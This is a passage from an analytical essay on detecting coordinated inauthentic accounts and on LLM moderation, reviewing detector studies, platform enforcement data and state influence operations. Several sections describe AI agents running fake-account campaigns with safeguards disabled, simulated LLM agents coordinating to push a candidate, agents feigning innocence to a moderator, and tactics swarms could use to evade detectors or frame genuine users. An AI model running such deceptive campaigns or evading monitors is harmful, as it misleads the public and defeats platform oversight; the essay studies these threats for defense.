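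The TikTok study is also among the better evidence on activists, although it gives no error rate because there was no list of genuine and fake accounts to check against. Luceri and colleagues warn that their method could mislabel legitimate activism or help someone suppress dissent. Research on protest supports this concern. In Giglietto's summary, a 2026 study by Kulichkina found that coordinated activity around the 2022 protests against China's COVID policy was used both to mobilize and to repress. Another, by Graham, found that "botting" is often a form of participatory culture rather than manipulation.

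### Similarity that needs no plan

People can act alike without having agreed to, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. A detector therefore needs an estimate of how much similarity to expect from ordinary users.

Claims of cooperation between governments show what can happen without one. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported signs of strategic interaction among influence operations from thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, re-examined the question with data on 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to state actors. They added control accounts, which belonged to people who had used the same hashtags on the same days. For retweets and replies they gave each operation account a score:

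suspiciousness = (S / T) × (S / P)

Each account's score was S/T × S/P, where S is the number of times it retweeted or replied to the other state's operation, T is its total number of retweets and replies, and P is the number of original posts by the other operation. If an account made ten retweets, and five of them were of an operation with 100 posts, it would score 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The researchers also compared the links, hashtags, retweets and wording that accounts had in common, then tested whether the operation accounts scored higher than the controls.

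In 197 tests, no pair of states showed a statistically significant link. The operations of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which the dataset combines, had appeared to be linked to Qatar's, but compared with the controls, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance is at work.) This removes the evidence that the governments cooperated but doesn't prove that they never did, since they could have divided up topics in private.

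In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) applied the same idea to every pair of accounts. For each item that both accounts had posted or reacted to, they measured the average time gap between the two accounts' actions. They then assigned new random times 100 times, using a null model of ordinary behavior, and counted how often the random gap was at least as short as the real one. If the random gap was always longer, the p-value is 1/101, about 0.01.

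A detector's results depend heavily on the choice of null model. Suppose the residents and the contractor's accounts all share the petition in the hour after a public meeting. One null model spreads each account's actions evenly over the period in which it was active. Gaps of a few minutes between shares then look extraordinary, and the residents wrongly come under suspicion along with the contractor's accounts. Another null model draws random times from the moments when anyone shared the petition. Since everyone shared it in the same hour, short gaps look normal, and the contractor's accounts go undetected.

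Iannucci and colleagues tested four null models on the 26 operations, using seven kinds of shared action. The two models that spread actions evenly worked best. For reposts, the better of the two reached a median F1 of 0.62, against 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods on the same operations. Over all seven actions, its median F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.18 for the model that allows for an item's popularity. These scores are generous because the researchers gave the detector the number of operation accounts to look for. The earlier methods' scores are generous too, because they count only the cluster that best matched the operation.

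A more worrying result is that the methods found a group significantly denser than chance in nearly every network, whether or not that group was the operation. With the best null model, the researchers calculated that the signal was too weak for any method to detect reliably in ten combinations of operation and action. The main detector still returned a significantly dense group in all ten, but none of these groups contained more operation accounts than a random selection would be likely to. A tight cluster alone is therefore not evidence of a campaign.

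The same study calculated how strong a signal must be for a fast method to find a group of a given size. Each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for accounts that act independently. If k accounts among n coordinate, a standard method detects them once the average score within the group exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

Another method works better for larger groups. To be detected, forty accounts among 1,000 need an average score of 0.81, or a typical p-value of about 0.16 for each pair, so they need only be loosely synchronized. Six accounts, the number of Facebook accounts in the network that Meta removed before the Hungarian election, need a score of 6.3, or a typical p-value of about 0.0007, which 100 random replays of a single shared link cannot produce. The formula assumes that pairs are independent and that the whole group behaves alike, and neither is quite true. Still,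 it suggests that a residents' association is much easier to detect than a small covert network.

### Scores on known operations

With labeled data, researchers can at least check which clusters belong to an operation. Mannocci and colleagues used the largest Russian campaign in Twitter's archive, with 3,293 operation accounts and 31,303 control accounts. They compared accounts on retweets, replies, links, mentions and hashtags, and tried several ways of combining the five. The table shows the three largest clusters that Louvain, a common algorithm, found with four of these methods.

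| Method | Largest cluster | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets only | 292 accounts, all operation | 234, all operation | 200, all operation |
| Links only | 208, all operation | 182, all controls | 82, all controls |
| A tie on any of the five | 476, all controls | 448, 99% operation | 442, all controls |
| All five as linked layers | 1,020, 99.9% operation | 922, all controls | 905, all operation |

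This clean separation, which Mannocci and colleagues regard as a success, shows that operation accounts rarely mix with others. But ordinary people formed clusters just as large and pure. Without the labels, a reader of the last row would see three groups of about a thousand accounts each and would not know that one of them was made up of ordinary people. Requiring a tie on all five actions does not solve this, because it left only six accounts in the Russian data and 257 of nearly 40,000 in the British data.

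Another approach compares each account with its own past. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. They split the string into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Accounts in the same operation tended to change in similar ways, so a classifier could learn the pattern. Over 32 campaigns, the classifier's average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a method based on timing, 0.56 for one based on shared hashtags and 0.53 for one based on shared retweets.

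Several features of the test make the new method look better than it would in use:

- Each campaign had equal numbers of operation and control accounts. A program that flags everyone in such a test has an F1 of 0.67, and the hashtag method scored exactly 0.67 on nine campaigns, so the older methods were a weak standard of comparison.
- The classifier seems to have learned from the other accounts in the same campaign, and the patterns differed between campaigns. A platform would need to know part of an operation before it could find the rest.
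- The researchers tried ten settings of the classifier and reported the best.

The average precision was 0.89 and the average recall 0.88, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of the controls. That is far too many for a platform on which covert accounts are rare. The scores ranged from 0.71 for a Qatari campaign to 1.00 for one campaign from China and one from Venezuela.

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, used a more realistic mixture of accounts. Their 12,064 Reddit users included 99, about one in 120, that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. They judged each account separately by what the user did after each event, such as starting a new thread or replying to someone. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the posts, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

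The best behavioral classifier had a median macro-F1 of 94.9%, and the text classifier had 91.2%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary users. The F1 for ordinary users must be close to 100% because there are so many of them, so the F1 for trolls alone was about 90% from behavior and 82% from text. With only three actions per account, the behavioral classifier had a macro-F1 of 91.4% and the text classifier had 74.2%. This is good evidence that behavior can identify a troll before there is much text to read.

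The early success was possible because trolls often began by opening several threads in quick succession, while new users usually began by replying to others. But a resident who joins Reddit to warn the town about a data center would probably begin with threads too, and could be mistaken for a troll. Eighteen of the 99 trolls also behaved much like ordinary users, and all 99 came from one operation that ended years ago.

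### Language models as detectors

Language models have so far mostly supplied one of the signals in such tests. In the TikTok study, one model transcribed the videos and another compared the meaning of the texts. The comparisons produced clusters of ordinary partisans and people quoting the same speeches. A better model might not have helped, because these people really had said similar things.

However, detectors can still find an operation that uses fluent machine-written text. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested their method on 1,140 bots that had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Their classifier scored 0.94, while simple comparisons of retweets and of timing each scored 0.99. The operators had varied the text but let the bots share the same material on similar schedules, which more careful operators would avoid.

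Models that learn from the network instead of the text may do better on new campaigns. Giglietto mentions IOHunter, a model trained on networks of accounts, which its developers applied successfully to campaigns unlike those in its training data. He also describes a 2025 simulation by Orlando in which language models ran the accounts of an influence operation. When the agents were given only their teammates' identities, they coordinated almost as closely as when they planned together. A rule against "working together" would then have to cover agents that never discussed a plan.

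None of these tests asked an LLM moderator whether the people in a cluster were genuine. A model with only the posts and the network would face the same problem as a human inspector, because the single-issue resident and the contractor's accounts have shared the same two links. It would need account records or an answer from someone who knows the resident to tell them apart.

### Labels from takedowns

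Nearly all the scores above depend on labels from the platforms. Twitter chose the accounts in its archive of state operations, and Reddit chose the 99 trolls. The researchers counted an account as coordinated if the platform had removed it and as ordinary if it had merely discussed similar topics. Mannocci and colleagues call this labeling an approximation and use it because better data are scarce.

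The first problem is that the list leaves out operations nobody caught. Iannucci and colleagues were struck that the crudest null models recovered the operations best. The accounts in these operations apparently made little effort to imitate the timing of ordinary users. Operators may simply be careless, or Twitter may have caught only the careless ones, so that accounts that hid better never entered the data. If Twitter found an operation because its accounts posted in step, a detector that looks for the same pattern will do well on the test, but the test won't show which operations both miss.

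Mistaken suspensions are a second problem. If a platform suspended forty residents by mistake, the data would list them as members of the operation, and a detector that flagged similar people would be scored as correct. A model trained on these labels would learn to repeat the mistake. The newspaper classifier that used a commenter's past deletions had the same weakness.

A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who labels the accounts. Luceri and colleagues found that TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts they suspected of coordination, and concluded that its enforcement is lacking. If they had used removals as labels, as the Twitter studies do, the accounts TikTok left up would have counted as false positives. TikTok may have missed them, or it may have checked records the researchers could not see and decided that the accounts were genuine.

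The controls are also a problem because they are people who used the same hashtags as an operation on the same days, and there is no reason to think that many of them had organized. The error rates therefore mainly describe how often a detector flags unconnected people who discuss the same subject. Residents who agree on a template and a time would surely be flagged more often, but no study here measured how often, because none of the labeled sets identifies protest groups, fan clubs or unions. The sampling may also have made the task easier. The data include at most 100 posts per control account on the days in question, and Iannucci and colleagues think this partly explains why operation accounts stood out when the researchers assumed evenly spread activity.

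### What a second signal adds

The hypothetical detector with a precision of about 8% caught 900 covert accounts and flagged 9,990 innocent ones. An obvious way to reduce these false alarms is to add a second signal with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, and penalize only accounts that both signals flag.

If the two signals' errors are independent, the second also flags 810 (90%) of the 900 covert accounts and about 100 (1%) of the 9,990 innocent ones. Precision rises to 810 / 910, or about 89%, but another 90 covert accounts go undetected.

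But the people who set off the first signal by mistake may be genuine campaigners who post the same link at the same time because they belong to the same association. If 90% of them also set off the second signal, 8,991 innocent accounts remain and precision is 810 / 9,801, still about 8%. Precision stays the same because the second signal removes a tenth of the covert accounts and a tenth of the innocent ones.

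Real cases will fall in between. The next table assumes that campaigners set off the second signal 90% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time.

| Campaigners among the 9,990 wrongly flagged | Innocent accounts that set off both signals | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89% |
| 10% | 989 | 45% |
| 50% | 4,545 | 15% |
| All | 8,991 | 8% |

Even if only one in ten of the wrongly flagged accounts belongs to a campaigner, more than half of the people penalized are innocent, and most of those are campaigners. A company that tested its detector on random users would get the results in the first row, but the last two rows are probably more accurate during a local dispute.

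The signals in actual detectors overlap. In the British election data, 71% of the account pairs that Mannocci and colleagues connected through retweets were also connected through mentions. One clustering algorithm found the same large clusters with either signal. Replies and links overlapped less with the other signals, so they are better candidates for a second signal, though honest campaigners might still set them off.

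Iannucci and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice when combining signals. If a group coordinates equally on M independent signals, combining them should reduce the strength needed for detection in each by a factor of √M, so four signals would halve it. The gain was smaller on the 26 operations. In the typical operation, a pair of accounts could be compared on an average of only 1.34 of the seven actions, and different parts of an operation used different actions. With all seven actions pooled, the main detector's median precision was 4% to 22%, depending on the null model, and most accounts in the dense groups it returned were controls.

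A useful second signal is therefore one that honest campaigners seldom trigger. Matching hashtags and posting times do not qualify. One payment card used for forty supposedly separate accounts is much better evidence, because an association's members have no obvious reason to share one.

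## Evidence on faked, hidden and planted signals

A payment card shared by forty accounts stops being useful evidence once the contractor learns that the platform checks for shared cards. He can hide what his accounts have in common, get real people to speak for him, or make the residents look guilty. A detector's score on old operations therefore overstates how well it will do against him.

People also adapt to content rules. Someone who wants to insult a group can switch to code words that a classifier doesn't know. But a fraud manual is useless to its readers without the method, so rewording can't remove what makes it harmful. The contractor's posts contain nothing of that kind, so a content rule gives him no reason to hide. It also makes it hard for him to frame the residents, because he can't post from their accounts.

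### Campaigns run by agents

Fake accounts used to need people to open and run them. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the *New York Times* (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had handed this work to AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. The operators downloaded open Chinese models and in most cases turned off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted from them. The campaigns were crude, but the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, had nearly 80,000 followers, according to the longer text of the article in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026).

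One of the Israeli campaigns shows how little posts can reveal about intent. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used agents to run thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. An LLM moderator asked to name each post's purpose would have found two opposing groups of partisans, although one company ran both. Someone who discovered only the supportive accounts might have blamed Netanyahu's party.

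IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the activity was a safety experiment on how people could abuse poorly protected models, and conceded that the company should have told the platforms (ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026)). Meta said it had found and removed most of the linked accounts. The accounts were fake whether or not Sellek's explanation is true, so a rule against fake accounts would cover them. A rule that depended on malicious intent would have required Meta to decide whether to believe him.

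### Hiding the connection

If every agent writes its own posts without a shared script, a detector might have nothing to find. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network to see what traces such a campaign would leave. Ten agents had instructions to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. Forty others played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds per run.

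In the first version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds, reviewed their results and agreed on tactics.

| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
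| Re-shares that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | |

The overlap in the second row is the TF-IDF cosine measure from the petition example. It was more than twice as high for the campaign agents as for ordinary ones, even when the campaign agents did not know who else was in the campaign. The 82% is more striking, because an agent that picked authors at random would have re-shared its teammates, who were nine of the other 49 accounts, only about 18% of the time. Agents with the same goal evidently found one another without being told who the others were. When they could plan, several proposed that everyone use the same key phrases, which would have made them easier to detect.

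This is somewhat encouraging for detection. The researchers told the agents to spread a hashtag, but nothing in their description suggests that the agents were also told to look independent. The comparison group included both supporters and opponents of the campaign, so its low similarity doesn't show how similar forty people who agree would look. The residents all oppose the same project for much the same reasons, and the similarity of their posts might well be closer to the campaign's than to the average user's. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but did not report how many ordinary agents a detector would have flagged by mistake.

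Real operators may try harder to hide. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper for *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe swarms of agents that have lasting identities and memories, vary their tone and content, and adjust to the responses they get. Varied profile pictures, local slang and uneven posting rhythms could defeat detectors that look for accounts acting in step. The researchers also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots campaigns.

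That would change who is harmed by detection. Suppose the contractor's forty accounts imitate the residents' habits perfectly. A threshold low enough to flag thirty of the fakes will then flag about thirty residents as well, and raising it will spare both groups equally. The detector could still separate organized people from unorganized ones, but it could no longer tell honest organizers from dishonest ones. Schroeder and colleagues present much of their paper as a forecast. Only one detector test in this literature so far has included a deliberate disguise. In that test, Bot-Mod questioned agents that feigned innocence, and their disguise was simple.

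Some patterns are harder for an operator to give up because the campaign depends on them. Giglietto describes a 2025 paper by Yang that proposes signals based on how fast and how often accounts share links, on the grounds that their statistical regularity is harder to manipulate than the timing of posts. This is probably because an operation paid to spread links has to share many of them quickly. An operator loses little by delaying one post, but if he slows down all his accounts, he loses some of the reach his client is paying for.

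This approach should work best against large operations that run for months. The contractor's accounts need to share the petition only once each, so there is no timing pattern to measure. Party volunteers and fan clubs also share links quickly and often, and Giglietto's summary gives no error rates for them. Schroeder and colleagues want detection to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be exposed, but they don't expect any detector to be foolproof.

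### Borrowing real people

An operator who recruits real people has much less to hide. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators ran a Social Research Center that presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its apparent head was a fictitious person, but its staff were real. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators recruited local people, apparently without telling them about Russia's involvement, and much of what the center published seems to have been those people's own research. OpenAI concluded that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

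Every signal a platform could collect about such an employee would be genuine, including her name, phone, friends and probably her opinions. Questioning her wouldn't help, because she would answer honestly and be wrong about who employed her. The penalties Gleicher set out for foreign operations in 2019 covered everything connected to the operation, so applying them literally would remove the accounts of the people the Russians had deceived. A platform that wants to spare them has to limit its penalties to the center's page and the invented director, and tell the staff why.

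The Iranian operators used the reputation of publications by inventing seven journalists, polishing long articles and pitches to editors with ChatGPT, and placing nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the same difference across the campaigns. Stories planted in established media apparently reached more people than fake accounts did. A coordination detector that monitors only accounts would therefore have missed the more successful part of the Iranian operation, because readers who share an invented journalist's article are real people sharing a real publication.

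Daily Kos, a progressive American site, forbids "Pretending to be someone you're not". One of the invented authors posted in its community section, where staff don't review posts before publication. The posts were still up when NPR published its report, and their wording presumably broke no other rule.

Much of the evidence that exposed the Russian operators came from their own use of ChatGPT. They mostly had it write reports to their superiors, so their account of the campaign passed through OpenAI's systems. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that they had been looking for a shortcut and that it helped get them caught. A social media company could not have seen those reports, and neither could OpenAI have if the operators had run an open model on their own computers, as the campaigns described in the *Times* did. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the *Times* that no company can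 step in and shut such a model down.

Older methods still work when operators are careless. In August 2026, OpenAI described the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that Russian ChatGPT users had promoted. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. A scholar on the list learned from Fortune (2026) that the site was using her name, and others on it had died before the institute existed. UNICEF denied being a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank, but a reader can test that claim without device records or a theory of its intent.

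### Planting evidence against someone else

Mass reporting, as practiced by the network in Vietnam that Meta removed in 2021, is the most straightforward way to turn moderation against innocent people, who can come under suspicion without doing anything.

Suppose 2,000 people see a post. If one viewer in 100 reports a real threat and one in 1,000 mistakenly reports a harmless post, a threat draws about 20 reports and a harmless post about two. Twenty reports are therefore good evidence that something is wrong. But if the contractor reports a resident's harmless post from his 40 accounts, it will have about 42 reports, twice as many as a real threat. The count may still help a platform decide what to review first, but it is no longer evidence about the post. A model that sees the count may follow it anyway, as FlanT5-XXL followed earlier readers' labels.

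Under a content rule, a reviewer can check the forty reports by reading the post, and discount them if it contains no threat. The EU's rule against people who keep filing manifestly unfounded notices relies on this check. If the forty reports instead allege that the resident is a bot or belongs to a secret network, no text would settle the matter.

Schroeder and colleagues propose labels that would warn users about posts likely to come from a swarm, but concede that a swarm could use false reports to get its opponents labeled. They also expect people to accuse real users of being bots in order to discredit them. Both are predictions rather than documented cases.

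The similarity scores that coordination detectors use are vulnerable for a simpler reason. The cosine between a resident and a fake account is the same whoever copied whom. Forty accounts that copy her links and hashtags can pull her into their cluster, and she can't stop them. She also can't choose who follows her or likes her posts. A platform can limit the damage by counting only what an account did itself and by noting the order of events, because the first person to share a petition did not copy it from accounts that shared it later. None of the coordination studies tested whether a detector would flag a genuine account surrounded by deliberate copies, so the success rate of such an attack is unknown.

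Even an operator's own claim of responsibility can be false. According to NPR, the Russian operators sometimes took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors. An investigator who believed the reports would have tied genuine local events to a Russian operation and put the real organizers at risk. OpenAI avoided this by checking the claims against outside evidence.

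In another case, the operators apparently caused the event themselves, and other people took the blame. They said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. The false evidence concerned a school event rather than an account, but it also made others appear to hold views that might get them punished.

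### What a convincing account costs

A signal best separates honest accounts from fake ones when it is hard for an operator to fake and easy for an honest user to have. For example, Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter botnets. If a platform charged $1 per account, opening a network of 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000, while the contractor would pay $40 for 40 accounts and hardly notice.

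The fee becomes more effective if the platform also finds fakes quickly. An operator who needs n accounts running for T days, and whose accounts survive d days on average, pays roughly

cost = n × (T / d) × fee

Keeping forty accounts running for 100 days costs $40 if every account survives, but $2,000 if the platform closes them after two days on average. If the platform acts quickly on weak evidence, however, it also closes genuine accounts, and the residents who lose theirs have to pay again.

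Account age is easy to fake because an operator can open accounts and wait before using them. Schneier (2025), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, relays findings about a network of more than 50 X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. Someone created the network in 2023, but almost all of its activity began in January 2025. The defense technology company Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese operators on X had been repurposing old accounts instead of opening more. The number of active fake accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country over three years. Two Six suggests that the operators may lack the skill to open accounts with agents, or that X may be protected well enough to prevent this. If the second explanation is right, obstacles to opening accounts have some effect, though part of that effect is to make old accounts more valuable. A rule that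 treats new accounts as suspicious would miss these networks and flag real residents who had just joined.

Operators have begun to build relationships with users, which takes longer. Meta removed an Iranian network on Instagram that used fake personas, including a political scientist and a satirical cartoonist, to befriend American users before bringing up politics (The Record, 2026). Each persona had a detailed life story and several AI-generated photographs. Such conversations used to require patient staff who wrote good English, but a language model can now do much of this work.

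Separate devices and connections cost money and need upkeep, which is probably why operators still make mistakes with them. But honest people often take some of the same precautions. The Russian and Iranian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and many people also use VPNs to read sites their governments block.

| Signal | What faking it takes | Honest people who may fail the test |
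|---|---|---|
| Account age | Waiting, or reusing an old account | People who join because of a local dispute |
| Payment | Money for every account, and again after each suspension | People without a bank card, or whose card would reveal a name they need to hide |
| Separate devices and connections | Equipment and constant care | Families, library users, people evading censorship |
| History of relationships | Months of conversation, now partly automated | Newcomers, recent migrants, people who mostly read |
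| Proof of identity | A borrowed or hijacked identity | People without documents, dissidents, whistleblowers |

Proof of identity, in the last row, is the hardest signal to fake and the most dangerous to require. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that attackers can hijack verified accounts, and that real-name rules endanger activists who rely on anonymity. They favor letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. This protects users from other users, but not necessarily from the verifier or a government that can demand the records.

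They also worry that if platforms and readers fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame as signs of trustworthiness, attention will shift from ordinary people to celebrities and large organizations. Hardly anyone would then see the resident's post, even though nobody had removed it.

An LLM moderator could make this worse if it treats a short record as a bad one. A platform can reduce the harm by counting such signals only in the user's favor, so that ten years of ordinary friendships help clear her but their absence proves nothing. This treats account records in the same way as intent when it is an added condition. However, an operator with a stock of old accounts would benefit too. The contractor needs only forty, and their price may be too low to deter him, so the platform would need evidence of the deception itself, such as two supposed neighbors paying from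 one card.

### Knowing who is fake

Simulations have an advantage over platform data because the researcher knows exactly which accounts belong to the campaign. Orlando and colleagues did not have to trust a company's list of suspensions, and they could change one condition at a time. But they had to decide what the campaign would try to do, and their agents faced no phone checks, fees or suspensions, so they had no reason to hide. With fifty agents and three runs per version, the results support the claim that agents with a common goal can drift into coordination, but they provide little evidence about how easily Meta or X would catch them.

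Company reports describe real adversaries, but each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI sees what operators type into ChatGPT but has to use public sources to find out what happened to the output. Meta sees the accounts but usually not the instructions. Meta told Axios, for *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), that it had removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, which used AI, posed as everyday Americans and posted anti-Republican memes. This closely resembles the Iranian campaign in the *Times*, which relied largely on unnamed officials for its description. Outsiders can't tell whether the accounts were the same, so adding the reports together risks counting one operation twice.

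Such reports, like the labels researchers take from takedowns, leave out operations nobody caught and don't identify people removed by mistake. Schroeder and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behavior, with a process for dealing with false positives. This would give outsiders some way to count the false positives.

How many such mistakes a platform should accept depends partly on how much harm the campaigns do, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits on that operation. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of the newer campaigns on public opinion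 as an open question. The forty residents' case is different, because a town council that receives eighty objections, half of them fake, might well be influenced by the number.

A more useful experiment would have agents try to pass as a residents' association, include a real association in the same data, and report how many members of each the detector flagged. Researchers could run it with volunteers who agreed to organize a campaign, without waiting for a platform to release its records.

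## What platform data show about enforcement errors

Platforms release some records of their own enforcement, largely because European law requires it. These records include how many posts and accounts a platform removed, how many complaints it received, and how many decisions it reversed. Unlike the experiments, they cover systems acting on real users, but in most of them the platform itself decides what counts as a mistake.

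### Meta hands review to language models

On June 25, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was speeding up its plan to replace human reviewers with LLMs. According to heise's summary of the article, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), LLMs were handling half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. Older software already removed most violating posts without a human reviewer, so the LLMs had taken on half of the remaining work, not half of all moderation decisions.

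Summaries of the article disagree about when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), published on the day of the article, gives 2026. The later date is almost certainly right. In its December 2025 *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta still described tests and expected the transition to take "the next few years". In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had only recently started testing the tools. Most of the change therefore probably happened between March and June 2026.

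Meta says that in tests since March, its models made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing content policies and caught 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and the claim doesn't include the human error rate. If human reviewers got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong, but if the reviewers got 20 wrong, the models would get about 17. It is also unclear whether an "error" means removing a harmless post, leaving up a violation, or either. If missed violations count as errors, the two percentages partly describe the same improvement.

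Meta probably counts a model's decision as an error when its best reviewers disagree with it, because Meta says it compares each model's decisions with theirs before letting the model act. The models also learned from earlier human decisions, so a mistake that reviewers often make may not count as an error.

The claim is about enforcing content policies, and nothing in it indicates that the tests included account bans. In March, Meta gave early results for three areas. Its system for adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal log-in details that no review team had caught. The third area, impersonation, is the only one that depends on who is behind an account. Meta reported an 80% fall in user reports of fake celebrities, but that figure does not measure wrongful removals, since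 a model that closed every account with a celebrity's name would produce a similar fall while also removing fan pages and people who share the name.

Some of Meta's staff think the rollout is too fast. One insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or quietly hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight. Others complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If the 13% came from tests of Gemini, it may not hold for Muse Spark. Meta also has fewer moderators who could notice a problem. Its EU reports show a drop from about 7,700 in March to 5,900 in August, according to Drecksler (2026), who writes an e-commerce newsletter.

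The Oversight Board welcomed the reach of Meta's models, especially in languages that moderators had neglected. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, it also asked Meta to collect more data on how the models perform, publish the findings and accept independent oversight.

### One removal in ten

Meta publishes one accuracy figure for its whole system, the precision of its content removals. In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the middle of 2026. By Meta's own count, roughly one removal in ten is a mistake.

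Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. A much larger share of its removals could still be mistakes, because nearly all posts are harmless and stay up. Facebook and Instagram carry hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, an error rate of 0.02%, a fifth of Meta's ceiling, would mean 40 million wrong removals in three months.

A quarterly average can also hide a sudden failure. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but it did not say how many users lost posts.

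The labels behind such figures also change. Meta attributed several increases in measured violations during 2025 mainly to new reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labeled samples. It then began using AI to measure prevalence, its estimate of how much violating content remains on its services. Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. This is its best evidence that the models catch violations that previously went undetected, but the change in measurement happened in the same months and may explain part of the drop.

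All these figures concern content, and Meta's reports give no precision for accounts.

### The EU's database

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the European Commission a copy of each statement of reasons they give a user. The front page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the 180 days to early September 2026, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. Most of these statements do not concern speech. Kieran Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* attributes most of the total to a few marketplaces, above all Google Shopping, which delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

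The database has recorded account decisions especially poorly. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), the database had no field to show whether a decision affected an account or a post, so platforms filed account decisions under "other" and explained them in free text. The same paper notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive full automation in their own transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database.

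The Commission responded with a common template for the reports, effective from July 2025, which was meant to allow consistency checks between the two sources. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) carried out such a check on eight platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some submitted contradictory information to the two sources. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay between decision and filing was 31 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Outsiders can easily spot that error, but they have no comparable way to notice a wrong number of suspended accounts.

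### Posts and accounts on Instagram

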